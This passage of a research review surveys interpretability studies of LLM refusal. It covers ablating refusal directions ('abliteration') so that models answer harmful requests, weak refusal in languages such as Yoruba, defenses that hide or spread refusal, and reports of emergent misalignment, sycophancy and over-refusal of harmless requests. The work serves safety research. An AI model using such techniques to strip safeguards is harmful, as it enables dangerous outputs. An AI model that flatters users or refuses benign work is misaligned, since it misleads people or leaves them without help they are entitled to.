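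The strongest evidence for separate mechanisms would be a pair of ablations, each of which stops one kind of refusal and leaves the other intact. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reports something close to this in Gemma-2 9B. The researchers compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt is, and found the features most associated with each.

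| Ablated at layer 20 | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of questions about itself |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| 250 features associated with harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| 250 features associated with questions about itself | 95% | 35% |

Ablating random features made no difference. However, each percentage comes from only 10 to 20 prompts, and the drop to 35 per cent overstates how much the model's behaviour changed because the table counts stock refusal phrases. A language model judge distinguished open refusals from deflections, which avoid the question without declining to answer it. By its count, the second ablation reduced open refusals of questions about the model from 65 to 40 per cent, but deflections rose from 35 to 50 per cent, and only 10 per cent of responses did neither. The first ablation had a clearer effect, since 25 per cent of responses to harmful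 requests no longer refused or deflected.

Even a perfect dissociation would not show whether the model has two complete refusal mechanisms or two detectors that feed one mechanism. To distinguish between these, the researchers repeated the ablations at layers 9 and 31 and measured how far the model complied. The features for questions about the model itself already had some effect at layer 9, while those for harmful requests had almost none until layer 20. The researchers take this as support for two mechanisms.

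I would expect the same pattern from two detectors at different depths, though, so it doesn't settle the matter.

At layer 31, ablating the features for harmful requests increased the model's compliance with questions about itself nearly as much as its compliance with harmful requests. The most prominent of these late features concern apologies and safety warnings, which suggests that the two kinds of refusal share at least their final stage.

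In the same study, one kind of refusal took on the wording of another. When the researchers added the direction for harmful requests while asking Gemma about itself, the model kept refusing, but words about danger and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions had no such effect. The count also included stock phrases like "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects more formulaic refusals.

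### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The original difference-in-means experiments could not distinguish recognising that a request is harmful from refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by including harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

Zhao and colleagues examined activations at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. At the first position, activations for harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled those for other harmful requests. At the second, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model answered. The activations therefore seem to reflect harmfulness first and, a few tokens later, whether the model will refuse. In Llama 2, the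 directions found at the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so steering alone can't show that the two do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked models whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Models normally answer "No" for a request about baking a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

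That last result is ambiguous, because a direction with no effect would also leave the answer at "No". The reverse case is more informative. For a request about making a bomb, the normal answer is "Certainly", but in Zhao and colleagues' example, adding the refusal direction changes it to "No". If the direction represented harm, adding it should have reinforced "Certainly". It seems to push the model towards negative replies, whatever they mean in context. This suggests that the direction may be closer to the wording of a refusal than to a decision not to help.

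Arditi and colleagues computed their directions from tokens after the instruction, where this study finds that the model represents refusal rather than harmfulness. Their ablation therefore probably acts after the model has recognised the harm. If that is also true of Llama-2 70B, the model must have had some other way to refuse when the system prompt restored refusal, because the ablation would have blocked the original direction even if the prompt gave the model another reason to use it.

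The two steps are separate but connected. When Yeo and colleagues suppressed the features specific to each kind of harm, the activity of the common refusal features fell by 48 per cent in Gemma and 51 per cent in Llama. Suppressing much larger random sets of features reduced it by only 5 and 19 per cent, respectively. The harm features therefore seem to drive the refusal features, though about half the refusal activity remained.

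In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) found a similar sequence in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model represents harm in its middle layers. The change that accompanies refusal is largest in the last layers and almost perpendicular to the harm direction.

Adding the harm direction during a single pass through the network made refusal words more likely for a few layers, but the effect disappeared before the output. Adding it at every generated token restored refusal on 65 per cent of harmful requests that the model would otherwise have answered, compared with about 13 per cent for a random direction. It caused refusal on only 4 per cent of harmless requests. The harm direction therefore seems to affect refusal over the course of the response, not within a single pass.

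### Refusal across languages

The original experiments used English, and a model could have learned a separate way of refusing in each language. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this by translating harmful requests into 13 other languages. Ablating a direction computed from English prompts greatly increased compliance in all 13. Directions from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, usually raising compliance to around 90 per cent or more. The directions from different languages were roughly parallel, which explains why they were interchangeable.

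Ablating one language's direction stopped refusal in the others, which supports the idea of a bottleneck. If models had parallel routes to refusal, we might expect languages as different as Thai and German, which share few words and no script, to use separate ones.

Yoruba was the main exception. Gemma-2 9B answered 57 per cent of harmful requests in Yoruba before any ablation, compared with less than 1 per cent in English. Adding a refusal direction from English reduced this only to 28 per cent, while in most other languages it reduced compliance to zero. A model evidently doesn't always use a shared direction equally well in every language.

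The two multilingual studies explain such gaps differently. Wang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests are less clearly separated in other languages than in English, and they attribute the missing refusals to this. Kompella and Mahajan argue that Sarvam-30B does detect the harm and that the problem arises later. They found nearly the same harm direction in all six languages they studied, with cosines of 0.90 to 0.95. But the experts (specialised subnetworks) most associated with harm overlapped substantially between English and the Indian languages only in the middle of the network (a score of 0.43), and hardly at all by the last layer (0.03).

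Their results differ less than their conclusions do. The harm signal in Sarvam-30B was also weaker in the Indian languages, at roughly 60 to 70 per cent of its strength in English, and strengthening it restored most of the missing refusals. The signal may be present but too weak to trigger a refusal. The differing experts are another possible cause of the missing refusals, but their association with harm doesn't show that they produce refusals.

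### Parallel routes, successive steps or different behaviours?

For harmful requests, the evidence suggests that the model first recognises a particular kind of harm, which then drives a refusal signal that is largely shared across harms and languages. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harm directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do, and *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a study of how such directions develop during training, also found no single direction for all harms. Like the disguise detectors that Pan and colleagues found, harm directions can back one another up only when more than one responds to the same request.

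Refusals for lack of ability or information look more like a different behaviour whose final stage is partly shared with safety refusals. In Gemma, most of them persisted after an ablation that stopped nearly all safety refusals. A parallel route would also have to produce a refusal when the safety mechanism failed, for example by having the model decline to help with a theft because it has no body. Gemma can be steered into giving that reply, but after the best ablation it stopped refusing 97 per cent of the safety and policy requests, so it seldom cited inability instead.

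However, the model could answer most of those requests in text, so it had no reason to say it was unable to. A better test would use requests that a model has two reasons to decline, such as asking a text-only model to record a threatening voice message. If ablating the safety direction changed the stated reason but the model still refused, the two mechanisms would be redundant for that request, even though they normally handle different requests.

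## Does the single-direction result hold in other models, and can training change it?

In most of the models discussed so far, erasing one well-chosen direction stopped most refusals of harmful requests. The clearest exception is GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It is a mixture of experts, meaning each layer has 32 specialised subnetworks and uses only four of them for each token.

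Reblitz-Richardson computed a refusal direction for GPT-OSS-20B in three places and ablated each one on held-out requests from a wide range of categories. The direction from the end of the prompt reversed 4 per cent of refusals, and the one from the last token of the reasoning reversed none. A direction averaged over the whole reasoning removed 88 per cent of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. That last result is little use as evidence, because a model damaged badly enough will stop doing almost anything, including refusing.

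In the same study, a one-layer edit to the weights reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100 per cent to zero in Qwen 2.5 7B and OLMo-3, but only from 90 to 47.5 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the direction at every layer, as in the original experiments, almost eliminated refusal in Llama-3 8B, so editing only one layer may partly explain why Llama 3.1 still refused many of the requests.

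### What could make GPT-OSS different?

A model that writes out its reasoning could still refuse after directional ablation, because ablation erases a direction from the activations but not the words the model has already written. If the model concludes in its reasoning that a request breaks the rules, it can draw on that text when generating later tokens. Similarly, Llama-2 70B could still refuse after ablation when its system prompt included an instruction to avoid harmful content.

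The reasoning does influence whether GPT-OSS refuses. When Reblitz-Richardson began the reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was dangerous, the model refused in all seven cases. An argument that a harmful request was acceptable reversed six refusals out of ten, and five when the test was repeated. The samples are small, and the results don't show that the reasoning protected refusal from ablation. A direct test would compare the same ablation with the reasoning on and off.

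The Qwen 3 models also reason before answering, so they offer a rough comparison. The 8B model still mostly refused after its leading refusal direction was removed, although it is not a mixture of experts. But removing one direction was enough to suppress refusal in the 1.7B model, so reasoning doesn't guarantee resistance either.

The mixture-of-experts design might still contribute in GPT-OSS, for example if different experts wrote the refusal signal along different directions. Safety training could also matter. Reblitz-Richardson's models differ in developer, size, tokenizer and training all at once, so we can't tell from the study which of these is responsible.

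The exception also does not seem to be part of a general trend. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer releases of open models and found that refusal had not become uniformly harder to remove.

### What can a failed search prove?

The failed ablations in GPT-OSS rule out only the three directions tested, which were all estimated in much the same way. Another direction could still be critical, and a single successful ablation would be enough to prove that.

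GPT-OSS may have a critical direction that these estimates missed. In Gemma, one direction stopped most refusals, while another from the same dataset did almost nothing.

A model that needed several directions at once to refuse, like an AND gate, would stop refusing when any one of them was erased. If erasing any single direction leaves refusal intact, then either the model has a working substitute for each, or the refusal signal doesn't lie along a fixed direction and might, for example, change direction from one request to the next. Only the first possibility is redundancy, and the GPT-OSS experiments don't distinguish between the two.

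### Heads that suppress refusal at the end of reasoning

Other reasoning models have the opposite problem and refuse too little. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* traced this to the last few tokens of the reasoning. The paper trained a linear classifier to predict refusal from the activations and applied it at every token. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models. It then dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that end the reasoning, just before the answer.

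To find the cause, they passed each attention head's output through the classifier separately. A small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. Ablating about 3 per cent of heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10 per cent. Three per cent would be about 30 of the 1,024 heads in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

This effect is localised to a few components, whereas the single-direction result is about the space that components write to. But the heads oppose refusal, so removing them shows that a few components can block it, which is compatible with many others being able to produce it.

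A high classifier score in the middle of the reasoning could also mean that the model had recognised harm but never settled on refusing, because the classifier was trained on refused harmful requests and ordinary conversations. The ablation is stronger evidence than the scores because it changed the answers. It could have lowered the rate of harmful answers by breaking the output, although the researchers rescaled the activations to prevent this.

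### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried to train models whose refusal does not depend on a single direction. In engineering, a lock fails closed if it stays shut when the power fails. Coalson and Hong argue that refusal in current models fails open, because a model that loses one direction complies with requests it would otherwise refuse.

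Each round of their training has three steps:

1. Search for a direction whose ablation stops the current model from refusing. The search is the gradient-based one from *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*.
2. Erase that direction, and every direction found in earlier rounds, at all layers and token positions while the model processes harmful requests.
3. Train the model to refuse under these conditions, while keeping its replies to harmless requests close to those of the original model.

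If the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the $k$ directions found so far, the second step replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - Q_k Q_k^\top h.$$

For $k = 1$, this is ordinary directional ablation. The model can't use any of the old directions, so it has to refuse some other way.

Coalson and Hong ran ten rounds on five chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 14 billion parameters. In Llama 3 8B, erasing all ten directions together raised the rate of harmful answers only from zero to 1 per cent. They also trained a control in which each round erased only the newest direction, so the model could rely on older ones again. Erasing the control's ten directions raised its rate of harmful answers to 97 per cent.

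The tenth round of training erased the same ten directions, which makes the 1 per cent figure less surprising. The figure shows that the model can refuse without any of them, but not that one can take over when another is removed. Three of the ten, each added alone to harmless requests, made the model refuse more than 90 per cent of the time. But only the first five were noticeably active on harmful requests, and the last five had projections near zero. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds may have taught the model to refuse through nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for directions can't describe. It is therefore unknown what produces refusal once all ten are removed.

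A more demanding test is to look for new refusal directions in the trained models. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B after several kinds of training. The last column shows the share of 50 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that each model answered without any ablation.

| Extra training | Harmful answers, difference-in-means direction ablated | Harmful answers, direction from gradient search ablated | Harmless requests answered |
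|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 93% | 98% |
| Examples that begin harmfully and then refuse | 2% | 16% | 26% |
| Adversarial changes to the input embeddings | 0% | 13.5% | 18% |
| DeepRefusal, which erases one direction during training | 16% | 37.5% | 70% |
| Fail-Closed Alignment | 0% | 17% | 92% |

Two methods that never target a refusal direction resisted ablation about as well as Fail-Closed Alignment, but they also made the model refuse most of the harmless requests. Their resistance could arise without any new route to refusal, because a model with a lower threshold for refusing can lose more of the signal and still refuse. That explanation fits Fail-Closed Alignment less well, since the model trained with it still answered nearly all the harmless requests.

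The side effects were worse in some other models. The share of harmless requests answered fell from 72 to 46 per cent in Llama 2 7B and from 100 to 76 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. Average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by less than one percentage point in all five models. Each training step took about twice as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

Llama 3 8B still gave harmful answers more than 80 per cent of the time when its reply had already begun in a compliant way. The trained Gemma and Qwen models mostly resisted this. Llama's routes to refusal may still all depend on how the reply begins, which would be a different kind of bottleneck. Coalson and Hong did not test any reasoning models, so it's unclear whether their method would help a model like GPT-OSS.

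### Training against the loss of one direction

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) introduced an earlier method, ReFAT, in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They recomputed the difference-in-means direction every four training steps and trained the model to refuse harmful requests with that direction ablated. To control for the effect of ordinary safety training, they also trained copies on the same examples without ablation. The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers when they ablated the direction.

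| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 51% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 70% | 21% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 44% | 19% |

In Llama, training on more examples of refusal made almost no difference unless the training also removed the direction. The examples alone gave Gemma substantial protection, so ordinary training can evidently provide some resistance.

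With the direction ablated, the ReFAT version of Llama sometimes opened with a playful remark about the request and then declined it. Ablating the direction apparently still affected the tone of the opening, while something else produced the refusal.

ReFAT's reported results have not held up well elsewhere. Coalson and Hong left the method out of their comparison because they couldn't reliably reproduce them. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained eight models with ReFAT and scored the harmfulness of their answers from 0 to 1. After ablation, the ReFAT models averaged 0.64, compared with 0.46 for models with no extra training.

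The disagreement could arise because Brugere and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but it could also arise because the tests differed. Yu and colleagues ablated a separate direction at each layer, as they had during training, while Brugere and colleagues chose the layer whose direction worked best. ReFAT may protect mainly against the particular ablation used in training.

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that short, formulaic refusals concentrate the refusal signal in one direction. ("Abliteration" is a common name for editing a refusal direction out of a model's weights.) So they trained three small models on refusals that first describe the topic neutrally, then decline, then explain why.

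After ablation, the original models refused 14 to 21 per cent of harmful requests, while the retrained ones refused 91 to 97 per cent. The researchers computed new directions for each retrained model and chose the most effective one that left its output reasonably coherent. Even so, the ablation did more damage than usual. In the smallest model, the MMLU score fell from 59.6 to 54.4, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, nearly doubled.

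They conclude that longer refusals spread the signal over more dimensions. The damage could also mean that refusal became entangled with general abilities. Of the directions they tried, those that reduced refusal more also tended to harm the model more. Entanglement would make refusal harder to remove without damaging the model, but it wouldn't give the model a second way to refuse. Their main comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of length, because it was with the original models rather than with copies trained on equally many short refusals.

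The training experiments suggest that transformers don't have to depend on a single direction to refuse. Networks that mostly stopped refusing after one direction was ablated could learn to refuse without it. If so, ordinary safety training had not given them enough redundancy to keep refusing after the ablation, even though they were capable of more.

### Did training add a route or hide the old one?

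This inference assumes that the extra training created new ways to refuse. The training might only have moved the critical direction, or made it undetectable by the method researchers use to find it.

In principle, it is easy to hide a direction from the difference-in-means method. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation's projection onto a direction $q$ is above 0.5 or below $-0.5$. Half of harmful requests have a projection of 1, the other half have a projection of $-1$, and harmless requests have a projection of 0. The average projection is then 0 for both harmful and harmless requests, so the difference-in-means direction has no component along $q$, and ablating that direction changes nothing. Erasing $q$ would stop every refusal, so the model has no redundancy even though it passes the usual ablation test.

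INSEP, the method that Brugere and colleagues propose, is designed to do something similar. It trains the model to make harmful and harmless requests overlap along the difference-in-means direction while keeping its behaviour the same. In Llama 3.2 1B before training, a randomly chosen harmful request had a higher projection onto that direction than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.7 per cent of the time. After training, this fell to 48.8 per cent, about chance.

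Ablating the direction then had little effect. The harm score was 0.03, compared with 0.54 for the original model after the same ablation. Another linear direction in the activations still separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly, but ablating it didn't stop refusal either. Refusal depends on something else, which Brugere and colleagues have not identified. It could be a single variable, as in the example with $q$.

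*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) describes a method that replaces the activations that cause refusal with random substitutes and adjusts the components that read them, so that the model behaves as before. The method adds no backup for refusal, but refusal after ablation still improved by about 2 points in Llama 3 8B and 15 in Gemma 2 9B.

There is some evidence that training can also move refusal to a different layer. Young cites an experiment in which adversarial safety training shifted refusal in a 7-billion-parameter model to an earlier layer, where it still occupied only a few dimensions.

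Fail-Closed Alignment holds up better against this objection than the other methods. If refusal had moved to another direction of the usual kind, difference-in-means estimates from the trained models should have found it. Ablating the estimated directions produced harmful answers at most 1.5 per cent of the time in the four models tested. If training had hidden the direction as in the example, the gradient search should have found it, because it looks for directions whose removal stops refusal, without using averages. With the gradient search, the rate of harmful answers reached 17 per cent in Llama 3 8B and no more than 1.5 per cent in the other three models. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test INSEP against a direction optimised on the trained model.

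However, Coalson and Hong used the same search to choose which directions to erase during training. The models may have learned to keep refusing without the directions that search tends to find, so a different method, such as the classifier-based one that worked best on Qwen 3 8B, would be a fairer test. The most convincing evidence of redundancy would be to identify two routes and show that the model still refuses when either one is removed, but not when both are. Fail-Closed Alignment hasn't shown this, because its Llama model still refused after every identified direction was removed.

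The objection therefore leaves it uncertain whether anyone has trained true redundancy into refusal, but it gives much less support to the idea that refusal was already redundant. Before the extra training, removing either of two directions on its own made Llama 3 8B give harmful answers to over 90 per cent of the test requests, so the model had no effective backup for refusing those requests.

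## Which other behaviours depend on one direction or a few neurons?

Researchers have tested few other behaviours in the way they tested refusal, so it is unclear whether refusal is unusual in having so little backup.

### What would make a comparison fair?

Refusal and factual recall may seem to differ partly because researchers tested them differently. McGrath and colleagues disabled a whole layer in one place and let later layers respond, while Arditi and colleagues erased a single direction everywhere. Either what they removed or how widely they removed it could explain why recall recovered and refusal didn't. Refusal also mostly survived when Frank ablated a few heads, a method closer to how researchers have tested recall.

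*Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of the direction that controls which language a model writes in, has a good design for comparing behaviours. It combines steering, ablation and random changes of the same size as the steering. Its ablation moves the projection to that of an average activation $\mu$:

$$h' = h - \big((h - \mu) \cdot d\big)\, d.$$

This avoids the problem Marshall and colleagues raised about setting projections to zero. But the study intervenes at one layer at a time, so later layers could still restore the signal.

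Random controls are easier to interpret for steering than for ablation. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering Qwen2-7B along a direction for correctness changed its results on 617 questions by 9.1 percentage points, while a random vector of the same length changed them by $-0.8$. But ablation removes only the part of the activation that lies along the chosen direction. In a stream of 5,120 numbers, a random direction carries on average 1/5,120 of the activation's squared length, so erasing it changes very little. A direction computed from real activations usually carries far more. The random control therefore shows that erasing an arbitrary direction isn't enough to produce the effect, but it doesn't show that removing an equally large part of the activation would be harmless.

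Many studies only read a behaviour from the activations, which is weaker evidence than either intervention. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for detecting the concept was not the best for steering it. Directions closer to the difference in means steered better. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in Llama-3.1 8B for deception and for awareness that a situation is high-stakes, but the reverse for sycophancy. Even a direction that detects a behaviour perfectly may therefore be a poor choice to ablate.

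A fair comparison also has to measure side effects, as the original refusal experiments did.

### One or two neurons behind a true-or-false verdict

Ahmad and colleagues, who interpret self-repair as the release of existing opposition, studied how four chat models judge whether simple factual statements are true. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted, and kept the pairs that the model judged correctly. They scored each judgement by the difference between the average logits of words like "true" and words like "false", with a positive sign when it favoured the correct verdict.

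They then replaced the activations of selected neurons with those from the other statement in the pair. In Llama-3 8B, doing this to one of more than 450,000 neurons reduced the combined score for a pair from 7.78 to 3.67, or by 52.7 per cent. Changing two neurons was enough to reduce the score by 53.9 per cent in Gemma-2 9B, 54.9 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B and 56.6 per cent in Mistral 7B.

That is a high degree of localisation, but it isn't a bottleneck. The swap replaces evidence for the right verdict with evidence for the wrong one. If the effect is roughly proportional to the signal, just removing the neuron's signal would lower the score by about half as much. Even after the swap, the average score still favoured the right verdict in all four models, so the rest of the network usually carried enough information to outweigh the wrong evidence from the swapped neurons.

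Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core and measure every intervention on them as a dose, $\lambda$. A dose of 1 leaves a neuron at its normal activation, 0 sets it halfway between its activations on the two statements, and $-1$ is the full swap.

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The dose that removes the difference sets the neuron to the midpoint, 4. Setting it to zero, a common form of ablation, is a dose of $-2$ on the true statement, which pushes the neuron past its value on the false statement. On the false statement it is a dose of $+2$, which doubles the signal. An experimenter who zeroes this neuron would therefore weaken one verdict and strengthen the other, while believing they had removed the signal from both.

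### How later units respond

The next step was to measure how units in later layers contribute to the verdict as the dose changes. A unit here is a neuron or a single direction that a head or an MLP layer writes. Its contribution, $E$, is the amount by which the score falls when the experimenters replace that unit's activation with its value on the other statement. For most units, this was close to a straight line:

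$$E = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

"Own" is what the unit contributes when the core neurons carry no signal about the verdict. The slope $\gamma$ is how much that contribution changes when the core signal increases by one. For one late neuron in Gemma, own is $-0.195$ and $\gamma$ is $-0.653$.

| Core signal | $\lambda$ | The late neuron's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | $-0.195 - 0.653 = -0.848$ |
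| Removed | 0 | $-0.195$ |
| Reversed | $-1$ | $-0.195 + 0.653 = 0.458$ |

This neuron normally pushes the model towards the wrong verdict. When the core signal disappears, most of that push disappears too, and the model recovers 0.653 of what it would otherwise have lost. A standard ablation study would record this as self-repair, but the neuron hasn't taken over the core's role, because it still pushes slightly towards the wrong verdict. It pushes towards the correct verdict only when the core signal is reversed, because it opposes that signal, which then points to the wrong verdict.

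Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later units whose output affects words related to truth or falsity. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Sixteen had positive slopes, meaning they passed the core signal on, and 52 had negative slopes, meaning they opposed it. The ratio may differ in other units, because the researchers chose these for the words they affect.

If a backup stays off until the core fails, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. The researchers fitted a line to each unit's contributions at doses of 1, 0 and $-1$, then used it to predict the contributions at $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The predictions accounted for 65 to 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. Joining neighbouring measurements fits better, so the responses are a little curved, but there is little sign of a sudden jump. The size of the slope also correlated with how closely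 the unit's input weights align with what the core writes (correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). This supports the view that the opposition is built into the weights before any ablation.

### Is released opposition a kind of redundancy?

Recovery after an ablation is weak evidence that the model has a second route to the behaviour, because components that normally suppress the behaviour may just be suppressing it less. This possibility weakens the case for the strong claim that every behaviour has spare routes, but not for the weak claim that most components are dispensable.

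However, a negative slope doesn't always mean that a unit opposes the verdict. For one neuron in Mistral, own is 0.095 and $\gamma$ is $-0.093$, so it normally contributes only 0.002 but contributes 0.095 when the core signal is gone. A dormant backup would behave the same way. Ahmad and colleagues would describe this as two influences that normally cancel. On either description, the model has another source of support for the right verdict.

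*Own* is therefore more informative than the slope. If it is negative, the unit still opposes the verdict after the core signal has gone, so it can't be a spare. In the published fits, *own* is negative for roughly two-thirds of the 52 units. Most of the positive values are tiny, and only three are above 0.02, all in Mistral. For this task, released opposition seems to describe most of the sizeable responses, with a few possible exceptions.

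The case is less clear in GPT-2 Small. By far the largest slope in the name-moving task, $-0.886$, belongs to a head that earlier work had identified as suppressing the word the model is about to predict. Five backup name movers also have negative slopes, between $-0.018$ and $-0.127$. These slopes are compatible with Gong and colleagues' evidence that the backups aid recovery, since a head can respond in proportion to a loss and still help produce the right name.

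All of these findings come from short factual tasks with one-word answers. We can't assume that refusal works the same way, although it also has attention heads that counteract it.

### One feature for declining, none for being wrong

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared two ways a model can fail a factual question, by declining to answer or by answering wrongly. The main model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered 235 of 784 questions correctly, declined 147 and got 402 wrong. All 147 refusals were responses to questions about events after the model's training data ends, rather than to unsafe requests, and nearly all began with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff".

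Kazei used a sparse autoencoder to describe the activation just before the reply, with 50 active features out of 32,768. Several features accompanied refusals, including ones for hedging and apologies. One of them, feature 2191, corresponds to the word "As". Adding its direction once, at the end of the prompt, made the model begin with a typical refusal opening on all 30 questions tested, all of which it had previously answered wrongly. The added vector was a little under half the activation's usual length. The apology feature was active in 97 per cent of refusals, but adding its direction never produced an apology.

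This single feature seems to select only the opening word of a reply, and the rest follows from ordinary text prediction. Only about a third of the full replies were refusals. In the others, the model started with a phrase like "As of 2024" and then answered. Forcing the model to start with the same word, without changing any activations, produced refusals about as often.

Kazei also pushed the model the opposite way, by subtracting a direction taken from a classifier that predicts refusal. With the largest subtraction, 77 per cent of the refusals became wrong answers, while 93 per cent of the correct answers stayed correct. This suggests that refusing depends on the direction, though a large subtraction is weaker evidence of that than an ablation would be.

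A search for features that mark wrong answers found only topics, phrasing and formatting. Steering along a direction for correctness didn't help either, since pushing either way had much the same effect. Kazei concludes that wrong answers come from the model making its usual attempt without knowing the fact. The search used an autoencoder that captured only about half the variation in the activations, so it could have missed a marker in the other half.

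The missing marker for wrong answers isn't evidence of redundancy. Whether an answer is wrong depends on the world as well as on the model, so wrong answers may not share an internal event that several routes could produce. Refusal, by contrast, is the model's own behaviour, and the model can refuse in the same words whatever the question.

A direction's effect can also depend on how certain the model is. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports that steering towards "unknown" raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions that models got wrong while uncertain, but by only 2 to 5 points on those they got wrong while confident.

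### Emergent misalignment

A model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, sometimes starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is a useful comparison with refusal because both are broad behaviours that come from training.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the best-known result on directions for emergent misalignment, from *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo and colleagues, 2025). By the later paper's account, Soligo and colleagues computed difference-in-means directions from models fine-tuned on different datasets and found cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Intervening on these directions could increase or reduce misalignment. Misalignment would then closely resemble refusal, with many versions of the behaviour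 sharing one direction.

Li and colleagues found comparable agreement only between datasets in similar formats. In Olmo-3.1 32B, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of $-0.04$. They then ablated directions in the model trained on bad medical advice.

| Direction ablated | Misaligned answers |
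|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The model's own | 1.30% |
| From the model trained on insecure code | 15.28% |

Removing the model's own direction eliminated most of the misalignment. The last row is harder to explain. The second direction may represent something that normally limits misalignment, or removing it may have pushed the activations to unusual values. Either way, removing a direction associated with a behaviour can increase that behaviour.

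Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested removing and adding a persona subspace in Qwen 2.5 14B, with random controls for both. To find the subspace, Nadaf had the model read the same reply after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the reply was the same, the difference in activations reflects who is supposed to be speaking. Nadaf extracted the subspace before any harmful fine-tuning.

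| Intervention on the subspace | Misaligned answers | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Erased throughout fine-tuning | From 27.7% to 0% | 27.5% |
| Erased after fine-tuning | Reduced by 36% | No reduction |
| Added to the original model | Up to 45.4% | No misalignment |

The subspace was necessary for misalignment to develop, at least with this form of training. But when Nadaf removed it after misalignment had developed, about two-thirds of the misalignment remained. Fine-tuning may have created other routes to misalignment, or the intervention may have been too weak, since it erased the subspace at only three layers. The measurements don't distinguish between these explanations. Erasing a refusal direction at only three layers might also leave much of the refusal intact.

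When prevention was complete, the model also failed to learn the narrow task it was being trained on, and its score fell from 0.902 to 0. The intervention may therefore have stopped it from learning to give bad advice of any kind. Nadaf matched the random subspace for number of dimensions, but not for how much of the activation it carried.

Steering had a weaker effect in a larger model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Llama-3.3 70B gave misaligned answers 40.7 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Adding an honesty direction, taken from the model before fine-tuning, reduced that to 24.2 or 20.8 per cent, depending on the method. This reduction doesn't show that fine-tuning caused the misalignment by removing honesty.

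### Character traits

Anthropic's work on persona vectors represents traits such as "evil" as directions. According to Li and colleagues, the method takes the difference between activations under evil and kind system prompts. They also report its main claim about fine-tuning, that narrow training shifts a model along these directions and that this shift can explain emergent misalignment. The evidence comes from reading activations and from steering, so it doesn't show whether a trait would survive if its direction were removed.

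Li and colleagues dispute the persona explanation. They found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to questions that were closer to the training data in the original model's activations. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was about $-0.75$ across the four models compared. When they prompted the original models to act evil, the correlation was only $-0.08$.

This shows that fine-tuning and prompting spread harmful behaviour differently across questions, but they may still use the same direction, because fine-tuning could activate it more strongly on some questions than on others. Nadaf's subspace came from persona prompts, and erasing it prevented misalignment from developing. But the misaligned models in that comparison were trained on bad advice, whereas Li and colleagues found the clearest differences in models trained on code.

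### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy, for example by abandoning a correct answer when the user doubts it. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to detect sycophancy in Gemma-3 4B and Llama-3.2 3B, then steered the models along the directions the classifiers learned. In Gemma, a classifier on the residual stream was 99.6 per cent accurate.

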